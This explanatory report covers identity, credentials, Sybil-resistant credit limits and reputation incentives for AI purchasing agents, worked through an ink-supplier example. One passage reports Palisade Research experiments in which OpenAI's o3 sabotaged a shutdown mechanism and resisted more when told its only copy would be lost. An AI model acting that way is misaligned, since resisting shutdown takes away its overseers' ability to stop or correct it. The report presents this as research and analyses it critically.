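Grouping agents by funding spares people an identity check, but it repeats the flagging method's errors, so two strangers who used the same exchange might have to share one limit. The supplier has similar clues, such as a delivery address or payment card that several agents use. Somebody would notice if €10,000 of ink a day went to one warehouse, but a careful fraudster would use many addresses.

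Pooling limits by verified owner is more reliable, but it has some complications. One person can control several companies, so the supplier has to pool limits by the people behind the companies rather than by company name. When a commercial service runs agents for thousands of customers, each customer needs a separate limit, or strangers will use up each other's limits. A large company with 200 real departments may need more than €2,000 a day, and the supplier can raise the company's limit after checking its finances.

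Pooling also works when a registrar keeps the owner's name private, as long as it gives the supplier the same code for all of that owner's agents.

None of this applies to the 200 agents in the opening example, because they have 200 email addresses and no verified owner. The supplier could refuse credit to all such agents. Otherwise it needs a limit that works even when it can't tell who controls them.

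### AgentValve: a limit on what all the Sybil identities can take

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that provides such a limit for payments. A controller can create as many identities as he likes, but AgentValve caps the total that honest buyers can have at risk with all of them. The system protects buyers from dishonest sellers, so in this case the design office is the party at risk.

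AgentValve represents trust as a network of arrows between agents. An arrow with a capacity of €10 from one agent to another means that the first trusts the second with up to €10. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more chains of arrows can together carry the full price.

Suppose the purchasing agent is trying to pay €5 to a seller it has never used. The purchasing agent has an arrow to a print shop's agent, which has an arrow to the seller.

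1. A program outside the blockchain looks for a route and finds the one through the print shop.
2. AgentValve's smart contract checks that both arrows have €5 available. It then sends the money straight from the office to the seller and reserves €5 on each arrow, so that no other payment can use that capacity.
3. If the office reports that it is satisfied, the contract releases the €5 on both arrows and adds €5 to a direct arrow from the office to the seller.
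4. If the office reports a failure, the contract permanently removes the €5 from both arrows.
5. If the office gives a neutral report or none before the deadline, the contract releases the €5 and adds nothing.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the cap with two honest agents, A and C, and a dishonest one, B, that controls four Sybil identities. Only two arrows lead from the honest agents to B's side, and each has a capacity of 10. B can draw arrows of 1,000 between its own identities, but every route from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two arrows of 10. These arrows form what mathematicians call a cut, and their total capacity limits the honest agents' exposure:

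exposure at any moment ≤ 10 + 10 = 20

Any payment from the honest side to B's side reserves at least its full amount on the arrows that cross the cut, and reserved capacity can't support a second payment. So payments still awaiting a report, plus any that the contract could still accept, can't total more than 20. This cap is the same whether B has four identities or 200. These identities can vouch for each other without limit, as in Douceur's argument, but the cap rises only when capacity on the arrows from honest agents rises.

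To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 owners of registered agents, with 1,628 directed links based on Ethereum payments between them. They treated five parts of the network as dishonest, one at a time, and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each, then repeated the test on artificial networks. They compared AgentValve with two simple policies that set an agent's limit by the number or the value of its positive reports. With 10,000 identities, those policies allowed 10,000 times the original exposure, while the exposure under AgentValve stayed the same.

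The result confirms that the prototype follows the proof, but it provides little evidence about how AgentValve compares with a well-defended reputation system. Neither simple policy had a way to filter out Sybil identities, so both policies' exposure was bound to grow with the number of identities.

### What AgentValve assumes and what it costs honest users

AgentValve's network starts from a set of "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes to be honest and whose arrows carry the first capacity. Someone has to choose them, so the system still needs a small version of Douceur's central authority. The guarantee also requires honest buyers to report on their payments before the deadline, and someone to tell the contract to release the reservations that nobody reported on.

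A new seller can buy its first capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, as long as the root's budget allows it. A fraudster would pay €10,000 to give 200 fake sellers €50 of capacity each, and he would only get his money back if he stole the full €50 through every one of them. He could do better by making honest sales first, since ten €50 sales to satisfied buyers would add €500 of capacity that he could exploit later.

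The cap also limits only the losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If buyers don't recognise a fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the capacity and they can lose the same amount again. With a cut of 20, they would lose 200 over ten unnoticed rounds.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by reporting failures that didn't happen, which destroys trust between honest agents. But they first have to pay honest sellers to get arrows into the honest part of the network. If a chain can have at most ten arrows, each €1 they pay can destroy at most €9 of honest capacity.

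AgentValve's main drawback may be that honest buyers can't make payments when the network can't carry them. In the network built from Ethereum data, only 1.8% of possible buyer and seller pairs had any chain between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 connected pairs and tried payments of at most about $12. With up to two chains of ten arrows each, AgentValve accepted 50% of the payments. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six arrows each, the same settings accepted 99%. AgentValve might therefore suit a mature market, but today's network has too few connections for it. Its fees of roughly $0.04 to $0.21 for the simplest payments are a minor concern by comparison.

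The ink supplier can use the idea without building a network, by putting one shared cap on all the agents whose owners it hasn't verified. If the cap is €1,000 a day in orders on credit, the fraudster's 200 agents can cost the supplier at most €1,000 a day instead of €10,000. But they could use up the cap early in the day and leave nothing for honest newcomers. AgentValve has a similar weakness, since a dishonest buyer can hold a reservation until the deadline and then make it again.

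A verified owner with a separate limit doesn't have this problem, because the fraudster can use up only his own limit. The design office therefore has a reason to complete its registration even if it never needs more than €50 a day.

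## Identity across sessions, copies and model changes

Completing its registration helps the design office only if the result still counts the next time its agent signs in. Suppose the supplier checked the office's papers in March and gave agent 4471 a limit of €2,000 a day. By June the office has restarted the agent dozens of times, edited its instructions and moved it to a newer model. The supplier has to decide whether the March checks still apply. It would face a similar decision if it had restricted the agent in March instead.

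### What has to stay the same

Six things could connect today's agent with the one the supplier checked.

| Candidate | Why a service might rely on it | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The service can check it on every request | A thief or a second copy can hold it, and the agent can lose it |
| Owner | The owner can pay for mistakes and outlasts any one agent | One owner can run many different agents |
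| Configuration | Instructions and tools shape what the agent does | It changes often, and outsiders usually can't see it |
| Memory | It holds what the agent learned from earlier orders | Many agents start each task without any |
| Model weights | They shape the agent's abilities and habits | Thousands of strangers' agents may run on the same weights |
| Behaviour | It determines whether the supplier loses money | It varies between runs, and a change shows only afterwards |

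The supplier only has to know why it set the ceiling, not which of these is the agent's real identity. If it chose €2,000 because a verified owner would pay for mistakes, the ceiling depends on the owner and on the key that ties orders to that owner. The office can change the model without affecting either. If the supplier also relied on an auditor's test, the model and the instructions matter too, because the auditor tested a particular combination of them.

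A privilege should lapse when any fact behind it stops being true, but a restriction should stay until someone shows that the reason for it has gone. Otherwise the office could report a new model when that would lift a restriction, and not report it when that would mean losing the €2,000 ceiling.

### Five cases

| Case | What changes | Permissions | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without memory | Memory | Carry over | Carry over |
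| Two copies under one key | The number of agents, and soon their memories | Carry over, with one limit for both | Apply to both |
| Replaced model | Weights and behaviour | Carry over if they depend on the owner; recheck if they depend on a test | Stay until someone tests the new model |
| Rewritten instructions | Configuration and behaviour | Carry over, but recheck if the agent's purpose or tools change | Stay until someone tests the new instructions |
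| Sale to a new owner | Owner | Lapse until the supplier has checked the buyer | Stay with the agent, while debts stay with the seller |

A restart without memory is the mildest case. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents can lack persistent memory by default, so a supplier that treated every restart as a new agent might have to register the same office each morning. Everything should carry over a restart except the lifting of a restriction that relied on the lost memory. Suppose the manager told the agent in May to avoid a certain outside seller, the agent saved this in its memory, and the supplier lifted a restriction as a result. If a restart wipes that memory, the restriction should return until the office puts the rule in the agent's standing instructions.

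When the office runs two copies under one key, both sign as agent 4471, and the supplier can't tell them apart by their signatures. The supplier can let both use the existing permissions as long as it counts their orders towards one limit. But it can't suspend one copy without the other, or find out which of them ordered 400 cartridges. A copy run by a thief would also sign as agent 4471, so if the supplier notices requests from two places at once, it should contact the office and ask for separate credentials.

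A new model leaves the owner's liability unchanged, so a ceiling based on that liability can stay. Kalyanasundaram would include the model version in the registration record, so someone would at least have to update the entry when the model changes. The supplier should withhold any permission it granted because of a test until the new model has been tested. Testing on live orders is slow. If the new model gets 5% of orders wrong, 50 orders have a 92% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>), but the office places only 40 a month. The office could instead give the new model last year's 480 requests, without sending the resulting orders, and compare those orders with what it bought. If the supplier had capped the agent because the old model misread a web page, the test should include that page.

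Rewritten instructions are harder to notice. The office can change "buy the cheapest paper" to "buy whatever we can resell" in seconds, while the key, owner and model stay the same. To learn of such changes without reading the instructions, the supplier could ask the manager to sign a hash of each new version. An unsigned version would suggest that an intruder had made the edit. The supplier can't tell from the hash how important a change is, because adding a single comma produces a completely different hash. An intruder who controls the agent's software could also keep reporting the old hash.

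When an AI agent is sold, its key, instructions, memory, model and behaviour can all stay the same, so none of them would alert the supplier that the person who promised to pay no longer owns it. For companies run by AI agents, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a rule from property law that would help here, under which a change of owner takes effect only once a public register records it. The seller would remain the owner until then, so they would have a reason to report the sale.

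Frequent rechecks can cause long delays. If the office edits the agent's instructions ten times a month and each check takes the supplier two working days, the agent could spend almost the whole month waiting. The office might then postpone security fixes or stop reporting changes. The company that hosts the model may also replace it without telling the office. The supplier can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent keep a low spending limit after every change except a sale. It can reserve rechecks for actions whose harm money can't repair, such as reading customer data.

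### Refresh tokens and stored keys

An agent that retains no memory between sessions must still prove that it is the same registered agent, so its software stores a credential that survives restarts. With WorkOS, this is either a durable API key or a refresh token that the agent uses to renew its assertion.

If the agent loses its refresh token, it can register again and ask the manager to claim the new registration, which will have a new number and no history. The supplier can still connect the two registrations, because a claimed agent's tokens also identify the user who authorised it. The supplier should attach restrictions to that user as well as to the registration number, or a lost token would clear them. An anonymous agent has no such user, so losing its credential ends both its history and its restrictions.

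A thief who copies the refresh token can keep renewing access, but a server can catch some thefts by replacing the token at each use and accepting each one only once. If the thief uses the token at 10:00 and the agent presents the same one at 10:40, the second use reveals that two parties hold it. The server can't tell which is the thief, so it has to cancel both parties' access and ask the manager to claim the agent again. An office can trigger the same response without any theft by restoring the agent from last night's backup, which may contain a token the agent has already used. If the office has stopped using the agent, there is no second use and the server doesn't detect the theft.

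Otsuka and colleagues describe a "token vault" that holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. The vault makes each call itself or returns a token that works for one call. Someone who copies the agent gets no credential to use elsewhere, and the office can cancel the reference. A thief who can reach the vault through the office's own network might still be able to use the reference.

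### A separate credential for each copy

The office can give each copy its own credential under a parent identity, so that two copies don't run under one key. The parent is agent 4471, with the owner's verified details and the €2,000 limit. Its copies might be 4471-A and 4471-B, each with its own key and a certificate that names the parent. The supplier counts both copies' orders towards the parent's limit, but it can see which copy placed each order and suspend one while the other keeps working.

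SPIFFE, the framework for software identities, can supply the copies' certificates automatically. Otsuka and colleagues explain that before issuing one, its reference implementation, SPIRE, compares details of the process, such as its user account and packaged software, with registered values. A copy on a thief's own computer should fail this comparison, but a second copy on the office's server could pass even if nobody at the office meant to start it.

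Arbel and colleagues use a similar structure. The holder of a master key issues limited tokens, so one copy of a home assistant may inspect the network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. A bank or shop checks the token and doesn't have to decide whether the two copies are the same agent.

The parent key is the weak point, because a thief who steals it can create 4471-C, 4471-D and so on, and the supplier will accept them all as genuine. If only the key of 4471-A is stolen, the office can cancel 4471-A and keep the other copies. If the office loses the parent key, its running copies keep working until their certificates expire, and then nobody can replace them. The office should keep the parent key off the machines that run the agent and use it only to authorise new copies.

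### Drake's rules on permanence and transfer

The April version of Drake's draft lets one identity have several hardware devices, so losing one key need not end the identity. The office could register its computer's TPM and a USB security key that it stores in a safe. To add a device, the agent signs with one that already belongs to the identity and then puts the new device through the usual checks. If the computer fails, the agent signs with the security key and registers a new computer, and the registrar disables the old one. The agent keeps its identifier and reputation.

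If the office loses its only device, it loses the identity for good. Drake intends this, because otherwise an attacker could claim to have lost the device and take over the identity with a device of his own. The office would have to register a new agent, but the supplier could still restore the €2,000 ceiling if it had based the ceiling on the owner.

Spare devices make loss less likely but theft more likely, because anyone who can sign with one of them could add his own device and have the office's disabled. Suppose that each year the office has a 5% chance of losing any given device, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting to use it. With one device, the two risks total 6%. With two, the total falls to about 2.2%, because the office would have to lose both. A third raises it to 3.0%, because the added risk of theft is greater than the reduction in the risk of loss.

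The April rules also make identifiers permanent, so nobody can reuse the identifier of a retired agent. Nor can a device back a second identity in the same part of the registry, even after the first is retired. Someone who buys a second-hand computer may therefore find that its chip is already tied to a stranger's retired agent.

An agent can usually change registrars without changing its identifier. To stop outsiders from moving it, the agent uses one of its devices to sign a random number from the new registrar. The April version also allowed organisations to run their own registries. An agent that left one of these would need a new identifier, and its old and new records would link to each other. Drake advises reputation services to follow these links but discount the earlier record somewhat. The discount makes sense for a good record, but it could let an agent with a bad record escape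 part of it by moving. The October version has one worldwide registry, so such moves may no longer happen.

Drake writes that identity is not transferable, but these rules can't prevent a sale. The record doesn't have to name an owner, so if the office sold its security key along with the agent, the registrar would still receive signatures from the same device. The supplier would have to check the owner again to discover the sale.

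### Why AI agents are hard to count

All these methods track a key or a device. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need to identify the AI itself. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable and coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues begin their argument for thick identity with the limits of blaming owners. An owner may be bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful one can't supervise every decision, since the point of using an agent is to avoid doing so. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the AI as well, for example by taking money it needs for its task. They argue, without claiming that agents are conscious, that a system that adapts to obstacles and costs will also adapt to penalties that obstruct its goal. To deter harm, a penalty has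 to affect the goals of whatever caused it.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. There are two bodies in both cases, so which treatment will work depends only on the twins' goals.

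Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why an AI agent's goals are hard to locate:

- An agent may split into a swarm. In their example, a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection.
- Models from different companies may work together on one task.
- An agent may continue while someone gradually replaces all its parts, like the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one.
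- Some instances exist only for one short task and others for years.
- Someone can copy the weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and it is unclear which copy then counts as the original.
- Nobody can reliably read goals from a model's weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

They define the unit as an entity, or a group of entities, that acts as if it had one coherent set of goals, however many models or copies it contains. In practice, they would count legal companies that AI agents run and people own, because outsiders can't directly observe whether something acts this way.

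Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included an added sentence stating that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the added sentence is more dramatic than the original prompt, so its wording may have caused some of the increase.

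Thin identity is mostly enough for the ink supplier. If the office pays for mistakes, the supplier can limit agent 4471's permissions without knowing whether its copies share a goal. Penalizing the agent would also have little effect after a restart without memory, unless someone mentioned the penalty in the new session's instructions. Thick identity matters more when no owner could have prevented the harm, which will rarely be the case with ink orders.

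### Recognising an agent by its model and behaviour

The key and owner can stay the same while someone replaces the model, so some designs check the software too. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. This suits an agent whose permissions depend on a tested model, but it would be too strict for the purchasing agent, which would need a new identity after every minor update. The scheme works only if someone compares the hash with the running model.

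Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to close that gap with a framework called ABCD. The letters stand for four kinds of information about an agent:

- The algorithmic fingerprint includes a hash of the model's weights, its architecture and its version.
- The behavioural fingerprint consists of measurements over a period such as 30 days, for example how quickly the agent responds and how often it refuses a request.
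- The cryptographic identity is an identifier derived from the agent's public key.
- Delegation links the agent to a human owner, who signs a statement of what it may do and between which dates.

The hash commits the owner to a particular model, but outsiders can't check it later because the owner keeps the weights secret. The framework therefore monitors behaviour, and raises an alarm if any measurement moves too far from its usual value:

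|observed value − usual value| > tolerance

In their worked example, Alice's trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. On day 15 it takes 280 milliseconds. This is 80 more than usual and exceeds the tolerance of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so Alice receives an alert and withdraws the agent's permission to trade. The agent has already submitted a $50,000 trade, but trades over $10,000 have to wait 64 blocks on the blockchain, about 13 minutes. Alice's withdrawal becomes final after about 20 blocks, in time to stop the trade. She has about nine minutes to act and still be sure of stopping it.

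The signed delegation also proves that the agent was Alice's. But if she had used a pseudonym, the framework could not make her pay more than any collateral she had locked in advance. Ramil and colleagues leave the rest to the courts.

The example's figures are illustrative, and Ramil and colleagues offer proofs and a threat analysis but no experiment. One theorem states that the framework detects a replaced model if the replacement moves some measurement by more than its tolerance. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show how often real replacements have so large an effect. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a rise of 30 milliseconds would have gone unnoticed. Detection depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. Elsewhere, they flag an agent that takes 220 milliseconds after promising less than 200, a difference that Alice's tolerance would allow.

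The check will also flag unchanged agents, for example when a network is slow. If a measurement follows a normal distribution, a tolerance of three standard deviations flags an unchanged agent 0.27% of the time. Suppose a service checks 10,000 agents once a month, someone has replaced the model in 20 of them, and the check catches 18. It will flag about 27 unchanged agents too, so 60% of its alarms will be false. Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more measurements to make evasion harder, but with 20 independent measurements and the same tolerance for each, the service would flag about 525 unchanged agents a month. An alarm is therefore a good reason to recheck an agent and hold its large orders, but not to revoke its registration.

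Behaviour is also more useful for detecting whether an agent has changed than for identifying which agent it is. The classifier that Wang and colleagues tested on browsing agents only had to tell software from students, which is easier than telling one agent from another. Two copies of the purchasing agent have the same model and instructions and behave alike, and other offices may use the same product. Ramil and colleagues accept that many agents can share one model hash and rely on the key to tell them apart. An agent that has lost its key therefore can't prove that it is 4471 by behaving like 4471. The supplier also sees little of the agent's behaviour, since it receives only about 40 orders a month. If the agent orders a new kind of paper, someone may have replaced its model, or the office may have a new client.

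## Discarding a bad record and the limits placed on newcomers

An honest office is harmed when its agent can no longer prove that it is agent 4471, but an owner whose agent has a bad record may want to lose that identity. Suppose the supplier cuts a claimed agent's limit from €50 a day to €10 because the owner hasn't paid his bills. He opens another email account, claims a new agent with it and can spend €50 a day again the same afternoon. This is an identity reset, which means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Unlike the fraudster with 200 agents, he needs only one at a time, so the supplier won't catch him by looking for large groups of agents.

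The restriction failed because a new identity was worth more than the restricted one. An owner who cares only about money will avoid misconduct if

value of a good record − value of a new identity + cost of the new identity > gain from misconduct

This condition doesn't depend on how the supplier treats the old agent. Even if the supplier blocks that agent forever, the owner can pay to register a new one and be treated as a newcomer. To strengthen the penalty, the supplier has to make a good record more valuable, make new identities more expensive or treat newcomers worse.

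### Cooperation when names are free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick asked how much people can cooperate online if anyone can change names at will. They analysed a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
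| A player who cooperates gets | 1 | −1 |
| A player who cheats gets | 2 | 0 |

Cheating always gives a player a payoff 1 higher in that round than cooperating would, but two players who cooperate do better than two who cheat. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so players stay for an average of 1/α rounds. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old player with a new name.

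If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still there. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. This holds when no more than half the players leave each round.

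If names are free, a player who cheats can return under a new one, and the next partner will cooperate. The players could deter cheating by threatening that if anyone cheats, everyone will cheat from then on, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for rules that still work when players occasionally make mistakes.

### Newcomers who pay their dues

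In the arrangement they found, newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes cheats in return. Two established players cooperate with each other, as do two newcomers. A newcomer who follows the rules becomes established after one round. No player can gain by being the only one to break these rules, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

Established players need to cheat newcomers just often enough to make a name change unprofitable. If 10% of players leave each round, mistakes are very rare and the population is large, they need to do so about 58% of the time. A player who cheats gains 1, but has a 90% chance of playing the next round as a newcomer. He then loses 2 if an established partner cheats him, or 1 if he meets another newcomer whom he could have cheated as an established player. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.58 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or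 about 1, which cancels the gain.

The average payoff per player and round is then

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round, 5% if 10% leave and 14% if 25% leave.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better, provided that fewer than 30% of players leave each round, mistakes are rare and the population is large enough. Established players have to do better than newcomers on average, or somebody would cheat and come back under a new name. The community can't impose dues only in rounds that follow a violation, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Having established players cheat newcomers creates the necessary gap with the smallest loss in total payoff. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the gap widens by 3 while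 the total payoff falls by 1.

Players who make an honest mistake must also go back to accepting the limits placed on newcomers. If the others excused them, every cheat would claim to have made a mistake.

Real communities had already adopted similar customs. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers immediately. In an online support group for parents of premature babies, members learned that a girl who had talked with them for months had deceived them. They agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, but the suspicious atmosphere discouraged some newcomers.

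### The case for and against low limits

The supplier's low limits for new agents work like dues, and they also penalize owners of established agents who cheat and start again under a new name. Suppose a newly claimed agent can spend €10 a day for its first 30 days and €50 a day after that, and each €10 of orders saves its owner €1 compared with other shops. An owner who starts again loses €4 a day in savings for 30 days, or €120. That is more than the €100 that the fraudster in the earlier example made from an agent before the supplier blocked it. With a 20-day trial period, the owner would lose only €80, so cheating would be profitable.

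Every honest newcomer also loses €120. If 1,000 arrive each year, the trial period costs them €120,000 in total. An agent that takes €50 of ink a day for four days costs the supplier €200, so the trial period would have to prevent 600 such thefts a year to justify its cost. But the supplier doesn't bear most of that cost, so it may set lower limits than would be best for it and its customers together.

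Low limits also reduce losses to newcomers who plan to steal from the start, a group that Friedman and Resnick's model leaves out. Players in the model all have the same reasons to cooperate, and a reputation only motivates them to keep doing so. A thief with no honest business to lose may not be deterred by a €10 limit, but it reduces what he can take in four days from €200 to €40. For an agent whose owner the supplier can't identify, this may be the better argument for a low limit.

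Low limits are still a wasteful form of dues. Friedman and Resnick note that schemes in which newcomers start with small transactions are less efficient than schemes that transfer something from newcomers to established players. Nobody benefits if the supplier refuses a €40 order. It could instead accept the order and ask for payment before delivery, so that the owner pays a little earlier and the supplier gives no credit. The supplier could therefore let new agents buy more if they pay in advance, and use low limits mainly for credit and access to data.

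Turnover is another reason to keep records by owner. A market that treats each short-lived agent as a newcomer would have a very high turnover rate (α), so even an office that the supplier has dealt with for years would continue to face the limits placed on newcomers.

### Fees, deposits and names issued once

An entry fee puts an explicit price on a new name, so other players can treat newcomers well. But people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which 10% of players leave each round and a rich player feels a fee only one-hundredth as strongly as a poor one. The fee must be about 111 to deter a rich player from gaining 1 by cheating, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is roughly 1. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 from the whole game, so he would not join.

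A deposit avoids the weakness of restrictions, because an owner who has forfeited €500 can't recover it by changing names. Honest owners get their deposits back. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote. They thought many internet users would distrust a central authority, and someone has to decide when a player forfeits a deposit.

Some newer designs leave the decision to software. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), each provider pays a minimum deposit on entry. If the provider fails a check, a program on a blockchain takes a fraction of the deposit and bars the provider until it has restored the full amount, so the penalty doesn't depend on the market to carry it out. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes that agents which lose their whole deposit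 might also have to be vetted again. Automatic penalties suit facts that software can check, such as a missed payment, but whether the office really wanted 12 photo cartridges is much harder for software to determine.

Friedman and Resnick preferred names that an intermediary issues only once to each person for a particular community. People could still join under ordinary names, but other members would distrust them. Choosing a once-only name would therefore show that a person intended to keep it, and honest newcomers would no longer have to accept worse treatment at first.

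The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. In the paper's analogy, a player puts a letter with her chosen name and a sheet of carbon paper into an envelope, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not had a name before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can show to others. A cryptographic "blind signature" can do the same. The intermediary could still guess her name if she used it immediately, so she should wait a random length of time first.

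For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one name per owner, not one per agent. An owner could still borrow another person's identity to get a second name. A name used everywhere would also let strangers connect activities the owner wants to keep apart, so each name should cover only a limited area, such as office suppliers. Since the owner can't escape a bad record, penalties for mistakes should expire, and one round of punishment was enough in the game with permanent names.

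### A model of honest work and theft

Gatta and colleagues examine the choice between keeping a good record and exploiting it for gain. Their model gives an agent's record two values from 0 to 1. The reputation level *F* measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity *M* measures how much evidence supports them. Twenty perfect ratings and 2,000 could give the same *F*, but the longer record would have a higher *M*. Customers entrust more business to agents with higher values of either.

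In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it works honestly, it also decides how much effort to put in, which affects its later reputation. If it steals, it loses its deposit and either continues with a damaged reputation or starts again under a new name.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The share of the entrusted business that the agent can steal | 0.5 |
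| *f* | The share it earns as a fee for honest work | 0.05 |
| κ<sub>S</sub> | The deposit, as a share of the business | To be calculated |
| *a* | The cost of tying up each unit of deposit for one period | 0.02 |
| κ<sub>R</sub> | The fixed cost of returning after a theft | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| *v*(1,1) | The volume of business at the highest reputation level and maturity | 1 |

Leaving aside the cost of effort, an agent with business *v* gets (θ − κ<sub>S</sub>)*v* − κ<sub>R</sub> from theft in the current period and (*f* − *a*κ<sub>S</sub>)*v* from honest work. For the agent with the most business, these are equal when the deposit is

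κ<sub>S</sub> = [θ − *f* − κ<sub>R</sub> / *v*(1,1)] / (1 − *a*)

With a return cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.35 / 0.98, or about 0.36 of the business volume. If the return cost is 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.44 / 0.98, or about 0.45.

Suppose an outside seller's agent receives €1,000 a day from customers in advance. If its deposit is €357 and returning costs €100, theft brings it €500 − €357 − €100 = €43. Honest work brings about the same amount, a €50 fee minus €7 for tying up the deposit. If returning costs only €10, the deposit has to be about €449 to keep theft and honest work equally profitable.

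### What the one-period comparison leaves out

The threshold is based only on today's earnings, so it can overstate the deposit the market needs. Suppose the agent's owner values each day's money at 95% of the previous day's. An honest agent that earns €50 a day is then worth €50 / (1 − 0.95) = €1,000 to him. If newcomers get almost no business, stealing €500 and paying €100 to return is worth little more than €400, so he prefers honest work even with no deposit. A less patient owner who values each day's money at 80% of the previous day's would steal, because honest work is worth only €250 to him.

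This changes if newcomers get plenty of business. Suppose new agents immediately receive €500 a day, half as much as the best-established one. After the first theft, the patient owner could steal €250 each day and pay €100 to return, keeping €150. Together with the first theft, this is worth €400 + 0.95 × €150 / 0.05 = €3,250, compared with €1,000 from honest work. He stays honest without a deposit only if newcomers get less than about 26% of the top agent's business, or less than about 7% if returning costs €10. These figures assume that an agent's reputation changes only when it steals, the limiting case that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly.

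In the full model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent compares the value of all its future earnings if it works honestly with their value if it steals. They prove that this problem has a single solution and that a better or more mature record is never worth less to the agent. They also find that theft becomes more attractive if an agent can keep its old identity and part of its record afterwards. After a serious theft, the supplier should therefore cut the agent's limits to a newcomer's level. Averaging the theft with hundreds of good orders can make it look minor.

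They then solved the model numerically on a 300 by 300 grid of reputation levels and maturities. Theft was the better choice at fewer points on the grid when deposits were larger, when the agent was more patient and, in general, when a theft forced the agent to start again.

In one set of calculations, the agent could steal 70% of its business, earned a fee of 6%, paid 0.05 to return and valued each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's. Reputations changed very slowly. Deposits of no more than 0.3 of the business volume were enough to make honest work the better choice everywhere. The one-period formula gives about 0.61 for the same values. That threshold may be a cautious choice, but in this case it would tie up about twice as much money as necessary.

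Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort of an agent that always works honestly, and may reduce it, because additional business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. They don't determine what happens if tying up the deposit costs more than the agent earns in fees, but suspect that such a deposit could encourage theft.

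### Raising limits after good conduct

A good record gives an agent more to lose, but it also gives the agent more to steal. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, Gatta and colleagues find that the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

θ > *f* / (1 − β)

where β is the value of next period's money compared with this period's. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. With θ = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, it is 1 for the patient owner and 0.25 for the impatient one. A better reputation therefore makes the patient owner less tempted and the impatient owner more tempted. The condition shows only the direction of the change, so an agent whose temptation is growing may still prefer honest work.

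Human sellers provide some evidence of this problem. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. A seller who plans to leave has little reason to protect a reputation, but some of these sellers may have left because their businesses were already failing.

The supplier should therefore be careful about raising limits automatically after a period of good conduct. Suppose an agent's limit rises from €50 to €500 a day after it pays every bill for 90 days. If it has 30 days to pay for each order, it can then take €15,000 of ink before the first unpaid bill falls due, so a fraudster might pay every bill for 90 days just to get the higher limit.

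The supplier can offer the same reward more safely by shortening the payment period as the limit rises. If the agent has to pay at the end of each day, it can order €500 a day but never owes more than €500. In the model's terms, the supplier has increased the volume of business while reducing θ, the share that the agent can steal.

### Whether penalties affect agents or their controllers

Gatta and colleagues offer a theoretical model whose parameters they chose themselves, and they leave a comparison with data from real agent markets to later research. They also assume that the decision-maker wants the highest possible income over time. This assumption fits reasonably well for a fraudster who controls an agent, but an AI agent itself may not care about its owner's future income or even remember a penalty from the day before.

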